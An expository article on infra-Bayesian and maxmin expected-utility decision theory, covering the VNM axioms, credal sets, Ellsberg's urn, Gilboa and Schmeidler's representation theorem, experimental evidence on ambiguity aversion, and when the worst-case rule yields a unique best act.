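# Infra-Bayesian decision theory: worst-case expected utility and when the best choice is unique

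## Expected utility, sets of probabilities and the worst-case rule

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn and choose when it cannot describe its surroundings with a single probability distribution. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing it in 2020 as part of research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. Its decision rule is older, and economists call it maxmin expected utility. The agent keeps a set of probability distributions, finds each option's lowest expected utility across the set, and chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. When the set holds only one distribution, this is the same as maximising expected utility, the standard account of rational choice since John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work in the 1940s. In both cases, several options can tie for best, depending on the shape of the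 set of options as well as on the probabilities.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern (VNM) dealt with lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, with probabilities the agent knows. For example, a bet on number 5 at European roulette is a lottery that wins with probability 1/37. If L and M are lotteries, then pL + (1−p)M is the lottery that plays L with probability p and M otherwise, with the probabilities multiplied out to give a single distribution over outcomes. L ≽ M means that the agent finds L at least as good as M, L ≻ M means that it strictly prefers L, and L ~ M means that it is indifferent. Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* discusses the axioms one by one. Here they are in symbols, with a small correction to the last:

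- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L. The agent can compare any two lotteries, if only to find them equally good.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then there is a probability p strictly between 0 and 1 for which pL + (1−p)N ~ M. Some blend of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle.
- Independence: for any N and any p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N. Blending the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was.

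Some people think continuity is too strong, because they believe no chance of winning £10 could justify any risk of death. Stefánsson points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a £10 note, even though crossing carries a very small risk of death.

The repair to independence is to state the axiom with "if and only if". Stefánsson's version runs only from the plain lotteries to the blended ones. Suppose an agent is indifferent among all lotteries with any chance of outcome A, however small, but strictly prefers each of them to outcome B for certain. Its preferences are complete and transitive. They satisfy continuity because there are never three distinct levels to compare, and they also satisfy one-way independence. Yet no utility function fits them, because indifference between A and an even chance of A or B would require A and B to have equal utility, and the agent prefers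 A. The two-way axiom excludes this agent, because blending A half and half into both A and B produces two lotteries it likes equally, although it prefers A to B.

With the axiom in that form, the VNM theorem holds. A preference over lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that L ≽ M exactly when the expected value of u under L is at least its expected value under M. Any preference defined by expected utility in this way satisfies independence. The expected utility of pL + (1−p)N is p times that of L plus (1−p) times that of N, so when we compare pL + (1−p)N with pM + (1−p)N, the N terms cancel and the result depends only on how L compares with M.

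The function u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. If u represents the preferences, so does u′ = a + bu for any number a and any positive b, and no other function does. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas and bananas to citrus fruit, and is indifferent between a banana for certain and a lottery with a 0.75 chance of an apple and a 0.25 chance of citrus. If citrus has utility 0 and an apple has utility 1, a banana must have utility 0.75. If the utilities of citrus and an apple are instead 10 and 14, a banana's is 13. In both cases the banana's utility is three quarters of the way from citrus to apple, and the agent's preferences determine only that ratio, not the numbers themselves.

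### Acts, menus and mixtures

Roulette is a convenient case because the odds are known. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished choices like this, which he called choices under risk, from choices under uncertainty, where the relevant probabilities are unavailable. Stefánsson's example of uncertainty is a bet on a football match whose result may depend on whether a hot-headed midfielder gets sent off. The bettor can list the possible outcomes but may have no firm probabilities for them.

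In such cases the agent chooses between acts. An act is an option written as the list of utilities it yields in each possible state of the world. For example, the act f = (3, 1) yields utility 3 in state 1 and utility 1 in state 2. If an agent tosses a fair coin to decide between f and a second act, g = (0, 3), it has an even chance of 3 or 0 in state 1 and an even chance of 1 or 3 in state 2. Because the coin's odds are known, the agent can calculate the expected utility in each state, so the coin toss is itself an act, (1.5, 2). Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) mix acts state by state in the same way in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*.

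The menu, K, is the set of acts available to the agent. If the agent can randomise with any probabilities, a menu containing f and g also contains every mixture af + (1−a)g, with a between 0 and 1. These mixtures are the acts (3a, 3−2a), which form the line segment from g to f when plotted on a plane. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so free randomising makes a menu convex.

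Randomising requires a trustworthy coin, however. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa, does not assume one, because an agent's random number generator may be biased or insecure, or another agent may be able to read it. It instead treats randomising as another deterministic action, in which the agent feeds a string of bits into a device that belongs to the environment and may or may not work. The small problems that follow assume a trustworthy coin wherever the menu is convex.

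### Credal sets and the maximin rule

If the agent has one probability distribution p over the states, the expected utility of f is p·f, the sum over states of the probability times the utility. An agent that cannot settle on one distribution can use a credal set C, a closed and convex set of distributions. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, explains why requiring the set to be closed and convex loses no generality. Expected utility is linear in p, so a blend of two distributions gives an act an expected utility between those given by the two, and adding the blend to the set never lowers the minimum. A set of two distributions and the full segment between them therefore lead to the same decisions under the worst-case rule. Closing the set only adds the limits of sequences already in it, and this guarantees that a minimum exists.

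The lower expectation of an act f is the smallest expected utility it has under any distribution in C:

min over p in C of p·f.

The maximin rule is to choose an act in K with the highest lower expectation. If C contains a single distribution, the rule is to maximise expected utility. If C contains every distribution over the states, an act's lower expectation is its smallest entry, because an average cannot be less than the smallest number in it, and putting all the weight on the worst state gives exactly that number. Most of the interesting cases lie between the single Bayesian prior and this fully cautious rule.

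With two states, let p be the probability of state 1, so that a credal set is an interval of values of p. Kosoy used the interval from 0.3 to 0.45 as her example when she explained the idea in 2021 on AXRP, a podcast on AI alignment research. The expected utility of f = (3, 1) is 3p + (1−p), or 1 + 2p. An agent sure that p is 0.45 values f at 1.9. An agent with Kosoy's interval values f at 1.6, its expected utility at p = 0.3, and an agent that allows every p from 0 to 1 values it at 1. The expected utility of g = (0, 3) is 3 − 3p, which is lowest at the upper end of the interval. The table gives the lower expectations of f, g and one mixture.

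| Act | p = 0.45 only | p from 0.3 to 0.45 | every p |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = (3, 1) | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1 |
| g = (0, 3) | 1.65 | 1.65 | 0 |
| 0.6f + 0.4g = (1.8, 1.8) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Widening the set of probabilities never raises an act's worst-case expected utility. But the agent's choice can change and then change back as the set widens. An agent restricted to f and g chooses f in the first column, g in the second and f again in the third.

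If the agent may randomise, the mixture in the last row beats both f and g in the second and third columns. With the interval, the lower expectation of af + (1−a)g is 1.65 + 0.25a for a up to 0.6, and 2.1 − 0.5a above that. It peaks at 1.8 when a = 0.6, so (1.8, 1.8) is the only best act. With a single distribution, as Kosoy notes, some unrandomised option always does as well as any mixture. Mixing helps here because f does worst at p = 0.3 and g at p = 0.45, so no one value of p is worst for both. Averaging the two separate worst cases, 1.6 and 1.65, with weights 0.6 and 0.4 would give 1.62. The mixture scores higher because the rule takes the minimum once, over the mixture as a whole, and the distribution that gives this minimum cannot depend on the outcome of the randomisation.

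The calculation has the form of a two-player zero-sum game. The agent picks an act, then an opponent, whom Diffractor and Vanessa call Murphy, picks the distribution in C that gives that act the lowest expected utility. According to Kosoy's thesis, Murphy is a mathematical stand-in for the agent's aversion to the uncertainty it cannot quantify, and should not be taken literally.

### From statistics to agents smaller than their world

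Worst-case reasoning entered statistics through Abraham Wald, who in 1950 called a minimax solution "a reasonable solution of the decision problem" when the experimenter has no prior distribution. Wald minimised the largest expected loss, which is the same as maximising the smallest expected utility. By the early 1960s, other writers had proposed intervals of priors. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989, with an earlier version in 1986) gave the worst-case rule the kind of foundation that the VNM theorem gives ordinary expected utility. It lists conditions on preferences between acts that hold exactly when the agent can be described as maximising a lower expectation over some credal set. These conditions weaken independence and add a preference for mixtures.

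Kosoy and Appel reached the same rule by working on a different problem, in learning theory. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment and a prior probability for each. If the true hypothesis is in the set and has a prior probability above zero, the learner's predictions about what will happen under its own course of action converge on the truth. Otherwise, there is no general guarantee that they will. Gelb gives an example in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. A learner assumes that a sequence of flips comes from a coin of fixed but unknown bias, and starts by treating every bias as equally likely. After n flips with h heads, it gives the next flip a probability of (h+1)/(n+2) of landing heads. Suppose the flips actually come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After seven flips the learner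 has seen five heads and gives heads a probability of 6/9, just before a run of eight tails. After fifteen flips it gives tails a probability of 11/17, just before a run of sixteen heads. Because the runs keep doubling, the learner keeps making this mistake however many flips it sees.

Richer hypotheses would handle this sequence but not the world in general. A learner has to compute with its hypotheses, so each one must be simpler than the learner. As Kosoy said in the AXRP interview, the agent "just is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". The hypotheses therefore cannot include an environment that contains the learner, or other agents as complex as it is.

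A commenter under Gelb's post challenges that argument with two rules for labelling a network of points. The first gives the size of the largest group in which every pair is linked, and the second gives the size of the largest group in which no pair is linked. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but a learner can find out which rule is in force by asking for the label of one network of n points with every link present. The label is n under the first rule and 1 under the second. So learning which hypothesis is true does not always require the ability to simulate it. The person replying in the thread accepts the example but calls such cases contrived. For the argument to fail in practice, someone would have to write down a class of hypotheses that a machine can feasibly learn and that includes an exact description of the real universe, which looks very unlikely.

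A credal set avoids the difficulty by describing the world only in part. Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0. The hypothesis is the set of all distributions that give this pattern probability one, and the odd-numbered bits can follow any law, including one that no computer could calculate. Averaging the set into a single distribution would defeat the purpose, because it would commit the agent to definite probabilities for the odd-numbered bits. An infra-Bayesian agent instead keeps many such sets as its hypotheses, with a prior over them, and can learn that the world fits one of them without having a full model of it.

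This use also gives a reason to attend to the worst case that has little to do with temperament. If the true distribution is anywhere in C, the agent's expected utility is at least the lower expectation of the act it chose. Choosing by the highest expectation in C would give no such guarantee. Kosoy told AXRP that the sets came from existing work on imprecise probability, and that the new step was to connect them with the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward. She and Appel also generalised the sets to objects they call infradistributions, so that an agent could update on evidence without going back on its plans.

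### Three questions about uniqueness

"Unique" has three senses in this literature. One concerns the utility function u, which the VNM theorem shows is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. That choice does not affect a maximin decision, because replacing every utility x by a + bx, with b positive, turns each lower expectation m into a + bm and preserves the ranking of acts.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent's preferences uniquely determine the credal set C, unless the agent is indifferent among all acts, in which case any set fits. Agents with different sets therefore rank some acts differently. For instance, extending Kosoy's interval to run from 0.3 to 0.5 reduces the lower expectation of g from 1.65 to 1.5. An agent with the original interval prefers g to a sure 1.6, while an agent with the longer one prefers the sure 1.6. The "non-unique prior" in the title of Gilboa and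 Schmeidler's paper refers to the many distributions inside C, which is itself unique.

Neither result addresses the question in the problems that follow, which is whether exactly one act in a given menu K attains the highest lower expectation for a given credal set C. Suppose the agent's utilities are fixed, C contains only the distribution with p = 0.4, and K consists of f, g and all their mixtures. Then f is worth 1 + 0.8 and g is worth 3 − 1.2, both 1.8, so every act in K ties for best. If C is instead the interval from 0.3 to 0.45, the only best act is (1.8, 1.8). The same act is also the only best one when C contains every distribution, so one cannot infer the credal set from a unique choice from this menu.

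## Ellsberg's urn: which axiom fails and what replaces it

An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random. A bet names one or two colours and pays $100 if the ball is one of them, and nothing otherwise. Daniel Ellsberg tried this problem on fellow decision theorists around 1960. They most often preferred a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow.

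Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that no probabilities can make such choices fit expected utility. He was challenging Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, in which a rational agent's preferences among bets determine a single probability distribution. Let r, b and y be an agent's probabilities for the three colours. Every bet has the same prize, so an agent that maximises expected utility picks the bet with the better chance of winning. Preferring red to black means that r > b. Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow means that b + y > r + y, so b > r, and no distribution satisfies both. The argument requires only that the agent prefer $100 to nothing, so changing the utility function does not remove the contradiction.

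### The four bets with a credal set

Winning the prize has utility 1 and winning nothing has utility 0. The states are in the order red, black, yellow. The contents of the urn fix the probability of red at 1/3. If q is the probability of black, the credal set C consists of the distributions (1/3, q, 2/3 − q) with q anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The last column of the table shows the results for a narrower set.

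| Bet | Act | Expected utility | Lower expectation, q from 0 to 2/3 | Lower expectation, q from 1/6 to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | (0, 1, 0) | q | 0 | 1/6 |
| Black or yellow | (0, 1, 1) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | (1, 0, 1) | 1 − q | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The maximin rule produces the usual pair of preferences with either set, because the bet on black does worst when q is at its lowest and the bet on red or yellow does worst when q is at its highest. Any interval for q that extends to both sides of 1/3 produces the same preferences. They also depend on the number of red balls being known. If C contained every distribution over the three colours, all four bets would have a lower expectation of 0 and the agent would be indifferent among them.

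The full interval makes a bet on black worth no more than a ticket that never pays. Ellsberg thought people were less pessimistic than this. He described them as not expecting the worst, but giving bad outcomes a little more weight than their own best guesses would support. His rule took a weighted average of an act's expected utility under a best estimate and its lowest expected utility over the set. With a best estimate of q = 1/3 and equal weights, a bet on black is worth half of 1/3 plus half of 0, or 1/6. The other bets also get the values in the last column, so here Ellsberg's rule is the maximin rule with a smaller credal set.

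### Where independence fails

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to decide between black and yellow. The result is the act (0, 1/2, 1/2), whose expected utility is half of 2/3, or 1/3, whatever q is. With the full interval, a bet on either color alone is worth 0.

This breaks independence. The agent is indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow, so independence requires it to stay indifferent when each bet is mixed half and half with a bet on yellow. But mixing black with yellow gives the coin toss, worth 1/3, while mixing yellow with itself gives yellow, worth 0. The coin toss is worth more because the two bets hedge each other. Fewer black balls means more yellow ones, so the chance of winning one bet rises as the chance of winning the other falls.

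The same failure explains the original four bets. Blending yellow half and half into red gives (1/2, 0, 1/2), and blending it into black gives (0, 1/2, 1/2). Blending "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" each half and half with a ticket that never pays gives the same two acts. An agent that prefers red to black and satisfies independence must therefore prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Blending in the ticket halves every lower expectation, so it keeps their order. Independence fails when yellow is blended in, because yellow hedges black but not red.

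Independence has to fail at hedges of this kind. The strongest hedges are pairs of acts that never move in the same direction between two states, such as the bets on black and yellow. *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* (Principi, Wakker and Wang, 2024) proves that an agent with complete, transitive, monotone and continuous preferences must maximise expected utility if it satisfies independence even just when blending these pairs. Such an agent therefore cannot choose as Ellsberg's subjects did.

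The timing of the toss also matters. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, distinguish randomising after the state is settled from randomising before it. If the coin is tossed after the draw, the agent has an even chance of the prize whether the ball is black or yellow. If the coin is tossed before the draw, the agent then holds a bet on either black or yellow, and if it evaluates that bet alone, it values it at 0. To count the toss as a hedge, the agent must therefore take the worst case over the whole arrangement, before the coin lands.

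### Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler used Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann's 1963 setting, in which an act assigns a lottery with known odds to each state. For instance, the coin toss between black and yellow assigns $0 to red and an even chance of $100 to black and to yellow. An act is written as a list of the expected utilities of its lotteries, so the coin toss is (0, 1/2, 1/2). A constant act assigns the same lottery to every state. In the axioms below, f, g and h are any acts, c is a constant act, and a and b are numbers strictly between 0 and 1.

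- Weak order: preferences are complete and transitive.
- Continuity: if f ≻ g ≻ h, then there are a and b for which af + (1−a)h ≻ g ≻ bf + (1−b)h.
- Monotonicity: if the agent finds f's lottery at least as good as g's in every state, then f ≽ g.
- Non-degeneracy: there are some f and g for which f ≻ g.
- Certainty independence: f ≽ g if and only if af + (1−a)c ≽ ag + (1−a)c, for every a and c.
- Uncertainty aversion: if f ~ g, then af + (1−a)g ≽ f.

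The last two conditions take the place of full independence. Siniscalchi (2005), in *A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors*, explains why constant acts are an exception: blending one in rescales and shifts the utilities by the same amounts in every state, so it cannot offset a loss in one state with a gain in another. Blending a bet on black with a sure 1/2 gives (1/4, 3/4, 1/4), which still does worst when there are no black balls. Uncertainty aversion covers the blends that can hedge, and requires only that they do no harm. An agent that maximises expected utility satisfies it too, because such an agent is indifferent between f and the blend. (Rules that attach a penalty to each distribution need a weaker form of certainty independence.)

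### From preferences to a set of priors

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences satisfy weak order, continuity, monotonicity, certainty independence and uncertainty aversion exactly when the agent ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over C, for some utility function u on lotteries and some closed, convex, non-empty set C of probability distributions. If the preferences also satisfy non-degeneracy, C is unique.

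The maximin rule satisfies both new axioms. Blending two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportion, scales and shifts their lower expectations equally, so their ranking doesn't change. If f and g both have lower expectation m, then both have expected utility of at least m under every distribution in C, and so does any blend of them.

In the harder direction, we start with preferences and have to find the set. For constant acts, certainty independence is the same as ordinary independence, so the VNM theorem gives us the utility function u. Each act then has a list x of utilities, one for each state, and the agent is indifferent between that act and some constant act. Let I(x) be the utility of that constant act. By monotonicity, acts with the same list have the same value, and raising an entry never lowers I.

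Certainty independence implies that multiplying every entry by a positive number multiplies I by that number, and that adding k to every entry adds k to I. I is also concave, which means that a blend is worth at least the corresponding average of the values of its parts. If I(x) = I(z), this follows directly from uncertainty aversion. If I(x) is larger, adding the difference I(x) − I(z) to every entry of z makes the two values equal, so uncertainty aversion applies. Subtracting half the difference from both sides then gives I(x/2 + z/2) ≥ I(x)/2 + I(z)/2. Continuity extends this to other weights.

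Because I is concave, each point x has a plane that touches the graph of I at x and lies on or above it everywhere else. The scaling property makes this plane pass through the origin, so its height at any z is a weighted sum of the entries of z. None of the weights is negative, because raising an entry never lowers I, and they sum to 1, because adding k to every entry adds k to I. The weights are therefore a probability distribution p, with p·z ≥ I(z) for every z and equality at x. C is the smallest closed convex set that contains these distributions for every x, and the lowest value of p·z over p in C is I(z).

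In the urn with the full interval, I(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁/3 + (2/3)min(x₂, x₃). The plane has weights (1/3, 2/3, 0) at an act that pays less on black than on yellow, and (1/3, 0, 2/3) at an act that pays less on yellow than on black. The segment between these two distributions is the example's original credal set.

To see why C is unique, suppose that a different closed convex set D gave the same preferences. One of the two sets, say C, would contain a distribution p that is not in D. A plane separating p from D corresponds to an act with a lower expected utility under p than under any distribution in D, so the act's lower expectation over C would be below its lower expectation over D. An agent with C would then prefer a constant act with a utility between these two values, while an agent with D would prefer the original act. This contradicts the assumption that C and D give the same preferences.

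This proof compares acts chosen to tell the two sets apart, but a menu contains only the available acts, and two of those can have the same lower expectation. In the urn, a bet on red and the coin toss between bets on black and yellow are both worth 1/3, and so is every mixture of them. If the menu consists of those acts, all of them are best, even though the agent's preferences across all acts determine C completely.

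The uniqueness of C also depends on using the maximin formula. Siniscalchi compares the maximin rule for q from 1/6 to 1/2 with a rule that adds three quarters of an act's lowest expected utility to one quarter of its highest, for q from 0 to 2/3. Under the second rule, a bet on black is worth a quarter of 2/3, or 1/6, and a bet on red or yellow is worth three quarters of 1/3 plus a quarter of 1, or 1/2. These values match the last column of the table, and the two rules agree on every other act too. We therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether the agent considers the narrow range possible and looks only at the worst case, or considers the wide range possible and gives the best case some weight.

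### How people choose

Experiments since 1961 have found the Ellsberg pattern many times, but it is less universal than the usual retellings suggest. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Ahn and colleagues (2014) in which 154 people each made 50 choices. For each choice, a participant divided a budget among three accounts, each paying out in a different one of three states. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion, as in the urn. The accounts' prices varied from one choice to the next. Participants could avoid the ambiguity by buying equal amounts in the accounts for the two states with unknown probabilities.

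For each participant and each theory, Dembo and colleagues calculated how much the budgets would have to shrink for the choices to be consistent with the theory. A score of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0.9 means the budgets would have to shrink by a tenth.

| Theory | Participants scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal probabilities | 28.6% |
| Weighted worst and best cases | 39.6% |
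| Equal probabilities, without requiring expected utility | 44.8% |
| Any rule that respects the known odds and treats the two uncertain states alike | 68.2% |

The theory in the second row gives weight α to the worse of the two uncertain payoffs and 1 − α to the better. When α is 1/2, it is expected utility. When α is higher, it is the maximin rule with q running from 2(1−α)/3 to 2α/3, which is the full interval when α is 1. The best-fitting values of α cluster just above 1/2, so the typical credal set is a narrow interval around 1/3. This theory fitted better than the one in the third row for 42.9% of participants and worse for 44.8%. In a parallel experiment, 168 people made similar choices knowing that each state had a probability of 1/3, and their choices were about as close to expected utility as those of the people facing ambiguity. Much of the departure from expected utility must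 therefore have causes other than ambiguity.

Other experiments also point to a modest effect. In *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2013) found that a large majority of subjects were neutral towards ambiguity, many others chose incoherently, and few were consistently averse to it or consistently drawn to it. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the points at which people were indifferent between Ellsberg's risky and ambiguous bets, and found ambiguity aversion only as a secondary phenomenon.

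The method of payment may hide some ambiguity aversion. Experimenters often ask several questions and pay out on one picked at random. Someone who chooses red and then "black or yellow" has an even chance of winning whichever colour comes up, and so does someone who chooses black and then "red or yellow". A subject who considers the session as a whole therefore has no reason to prefer either pair. Dembo and colleagues cite work by Baillon, Halevy and Li which found that paying this way roughly halves the measured aversion. They think the effect is much smaller in their own data, because participants could hardly coordinate a hedge across 50 changing budgets seen one at a time.

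The maximin rule fails to explain some choices even where people clearly dislike ambiguity. Akita and Nakamura discuss Mark Machina's example of an urn with 100 balls, of which 50 are red or blue and 50 are green or purple. One bet pays 100 on red, 200 on blue, 100 on green and nothing on purple. Another pays 100 on red, 100 on blue, 200 on green and nothing on purple. People tend to prefer the second bet, whose expected payoff depends only on how the green and purple balls divide. If these payoffs are utilities and every composition is possible, both bets have a lower expectation of 50, so the maximin agent is indifferent. Akita and Nakamura account for the preference by letting the agent narrow its set of distributions through mental effort, with less effort needed when only one division matters.

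### Is the pattern a mistake?

*Ellsberg 1961* (Moscati, 2024) traces the argument back to Ellsberg's first audiences. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa felt drawn to the usual preferences but thought they were an error. To show why, he compared two arrangements, each decided by a coin toss. The first gives you a bet on red if the coin lands heads and a bet on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. The second gives you a bet on black on heads and a bet on "red or yellow" on tails. Anyone with the usual preferences prefers the first arrangement whether the coin lands heads or tails, so it seems they should prefer it overall. Yet both arrangements give an even chance of the prize whatever colour of ball is drawn.

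This can lead to a loss if the second arrangement also pays a sure bonus of 0.1. Before the toss, a maximin agent values the second arrangement with its bonus at 0.6 and the first at 0.5, so it chooses the second. If the coin lands heads, the agent holds a bet on black plus the bonus, worth 0.1, and would give up the bonus to swap for a bet on red, worth 1/3. If the coin lands tails, it holds a bet on "red or yellow" plus the bonus, worth about 0.43, and would give up the bonus to swap for "black or yellow", worth 2/3. Because it swaps either way, it ends up with the first arrangement, which it could have chosen at the start and which is worth 0.1 less than the second with its bonus, whatever the colour.

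This is a serious objection to an agent that re-evaluates its position after each toss. An agent that keeps to its original plan never makes the swap, and can be indifferent between Raiffa's arrangements without contradiction. Whether an agent should keep to its plan after learning something is a question about updating. Ellsberg posed a one-off choice with no toss, so there is no opportunity to exploit the agent.

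Evidence also suggests that people avoid ambiguous bets out of a habit carried over from situations where it makes more sense. In most Ellsberg experiments, someone else knows what is in the urn, and it makes sense to be wary of betting against a better-informed party. Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference*, removed this asymmetry while keeping the ambiguity, and found that subjects then preferred the ambiguous bet. This weakens the claim that people dislike unknown odds as such, but it does not show that a deliberate policy of guarding against them is wrong.

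The best argument for the usual preferences is that they favor bets with a guaranteed chance of winning. Red wins with probability 1/3 and "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3, whatever the urn contains. A bet on black may have no chance of winning, and "red or yellow" may have a chance of only 1/3. Under Savage's theory, the agent must ignore the yellow balls when comparing bets that pay the same on yellow, but adding yellow to black turns an unknown chance into a known one. Moscati reports that Ellsberg counted Savage among the people who broke the axioms, thought it over and kept their answers. The usual preferences seem defensible for an agent that has no grounds for choosing a value of q and can stick to its plans. Using the full interval of values for q is harder to defend if the agent has good evidence that q is near 1/3.

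### Asking for less than uncertainty aversion

People who avoid ambiguity in Ellsberg's bets sometimes seek it in others, especially bets on unlikely events. *Cautious Dual-Self Expected Utility and Weak Uncertainty Aversion* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) therefore keeps the other axioms but requires a preference for blending only when the blend is a perfect hedge, meaning that it gives the agent an equally good lottery in every state.

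They illustrate this with an urn of red, green, blue and black balls in unknown numbers. One bet pays $100 on red or green, and another pays $100 on blue or black. A coin toss between them gives an even chance of $100 whatever the colour, so weak uncertainty aversion applies. A second pair of bets pays only on red or green. One pays $105 on red and $95 on green, and the other reverses those prizes. A coin toss between these makes red and green equally good, but the agent still gets nothing on blue or black. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom requires the agent to like this toss at least as much as either bet, but weak uncertainty aversion does not.

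For bets with a prize of utility 1, weak uncertainty aversion implies that the value v of betting on an event and the value w of betting against it add up to at most 1. Adding w − v to every entry of the first bet makes the two bets equally good. An even blend of them then yields (1 + w − v)/2 in every state. Weak uncertainty aversion requires this to be at least w, so v + w ≤ 1. Ellsberg's pattern satisfies this inequality because, with the narrower interval, black is worth 1/6 and "red or yellow" is worth 1/2, which add up to 2/3.

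The weaker axiom also allows an agent to favour long shots. Suppose an urn contains three colours in unknown proportions, and an agent values a bet on any one colour at 0.4 and a bet on any two at 0.6. The values of a bet on one colour and the opposite bet on the other two add up to 1, which the weaker axiom allows. But an equal blend of the three single-colour bets yields a sure 1/3, which is less than the 0.4 assigned to each. Full uncertainty aversion doesn't allow a blend of equally valued bets to be worth less than each bet alone, so no credal set can represent the agent.

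Nakamura and Yanagita represent preferences like these with a collection of sets of distributions and two imaginary players, Optimism and Pessimism. In one game, Optimism picks a set from the collection to maximize the act's expected utility, and then Pessimism picks a distribution from that set to minimize it. In the other game, Pessimism picks the set and then Optimism picks the distribution. The act's value is the lower of the two results. If the collection contains only one set, this is the maximin rule.

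After this change, the value the agent assigns to a bet is no longer a guaranteed lower bound on the bet's expected utility. If the three colours are equally common, the agent that values a single-colour bet at 0.4 has an expected utility of only 1/3 from it. Preferences also no longer determine the agent's beliefs in the way they determine C, because Nakamura and Yanagita's main theorem does not single out one collection of sets.

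## Two bets and their mixtures: when the worst-case rule leaves a tie

Suppose an agent must choose between the acts A = (3, 1) and B = (1, 3). If it knows nothing about which state holds, then C contains every distribution and each act's worst-case expected utility is its smaller entry. This is 1 for both acts, so the maximin rule leaves a tie.

Now let the agent randomise, picking A with probability t and B otherwise. This produces the act (1 + 2t, 3 − 2t). If p is the probability of state 1, its expected utility is

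2 + (2p − 1)(2t − 1).

When every distribution is allowed, the act is still worth its smaller entry, which is highest when the two entries are equal. This happens at t = 1/2, so (2, 2) is the only best act, and it is worth twice as much as A or B. Randomising gives the agent infinitely many new options and removes the tie.

### A tie that depends on one endpoint

Suppose the agent learns that state 1 is at least as likely as state 2 and has probability at most 0.6. C is now the interval from 0.5 to 0.6, so 2p − 1 runs from 0 to 0.2. If t is at least 1/2, the worst case is p = 0.5, where the product in the formula is zero and the expected utility is 2. If t is smaller, the worst case is p = 0.6 and the expected utility is below 2. Every mixture from (2, 2) to (3, 1) therefore ties for best.

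A's worst-case expected utility is 2 and B's is 1.8, so an agent that cannot randomise picks A. The tie appears only when mixtures are available. With a single distribution, allowing mixtures cannot create a tie where there was none. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, note that the best randomised acts under a single distribution are exactly the mixtures of the best unrandomised ones. If A were the only best unrandomised act, it would therefore remain the only best act.

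Moving the lower end of the interval by 0.01 in either direction removes the tie.

| Act | p from 0.49 to 0.6 | p from 0.5 to 0.6 | p from 0.51 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = (1, 3) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (2.5, 1.5) | 1.99 | 2 | 2.01 |
| A = (3, 1) | 1.98 | 2 | 2.02 |
| Best act | (2, 2) only | every mixture from (2, 2) to (3, 1) | (3, 1) only |

When the interval includes 0.49, state 1 may be slightly less likely than state 2, and any mixture that favours A does slightly worse in that case. When the interval starts at 0.51, favouring A raises expected utility under every distribution in C, so the agent chooses A outright. Its choice jumps from one end of the tied segment to the other, but the guaranteed utility hardly changes. If the true lower end is 0.49 and the agent picks A by mistake, its guaranteed utility is 1.98 instead of 2.

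The endpoint can also reflect how much an agent trusts an estimate. Suppose its best estimate is p = 0.6, and C contains every blend that puts weight 1 − ε on this estimate and ε on any distribution. As Jansen and colleagues show, an act's lower expectation is then a weighted average like Ellsberg's, with weight 1 − ε on the act's expectation under the estimate and ε on its smallest entry. A is worth 2.2(1 − ε) + ε, or 2.2 − 1.2ε, so the agent picks A when ε < 1/6 and (2, 2) when ε > 1/6. At ε = 1/6 the interval starts at 0.5, and the tie returns.

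### Why mixtures can tie

Suppose two acts in a convex menu both have the highest value, m. Because the lower expectation is concave, every mixture of them is worth at least m, and therefore exactly m, since nothing on the menu is worth more. The best acts therefore form a convex set, which either is a single act or contains a line segment.

The lower expectation is not strictly concave for any C. Strict concavity would rule out the segment, because a mixture of two different acts would always be worth more than the average of their values. But doubling every entry of an act doubles its lower expectation, so a mixture of an act with its double is worth exactly the average of their values.

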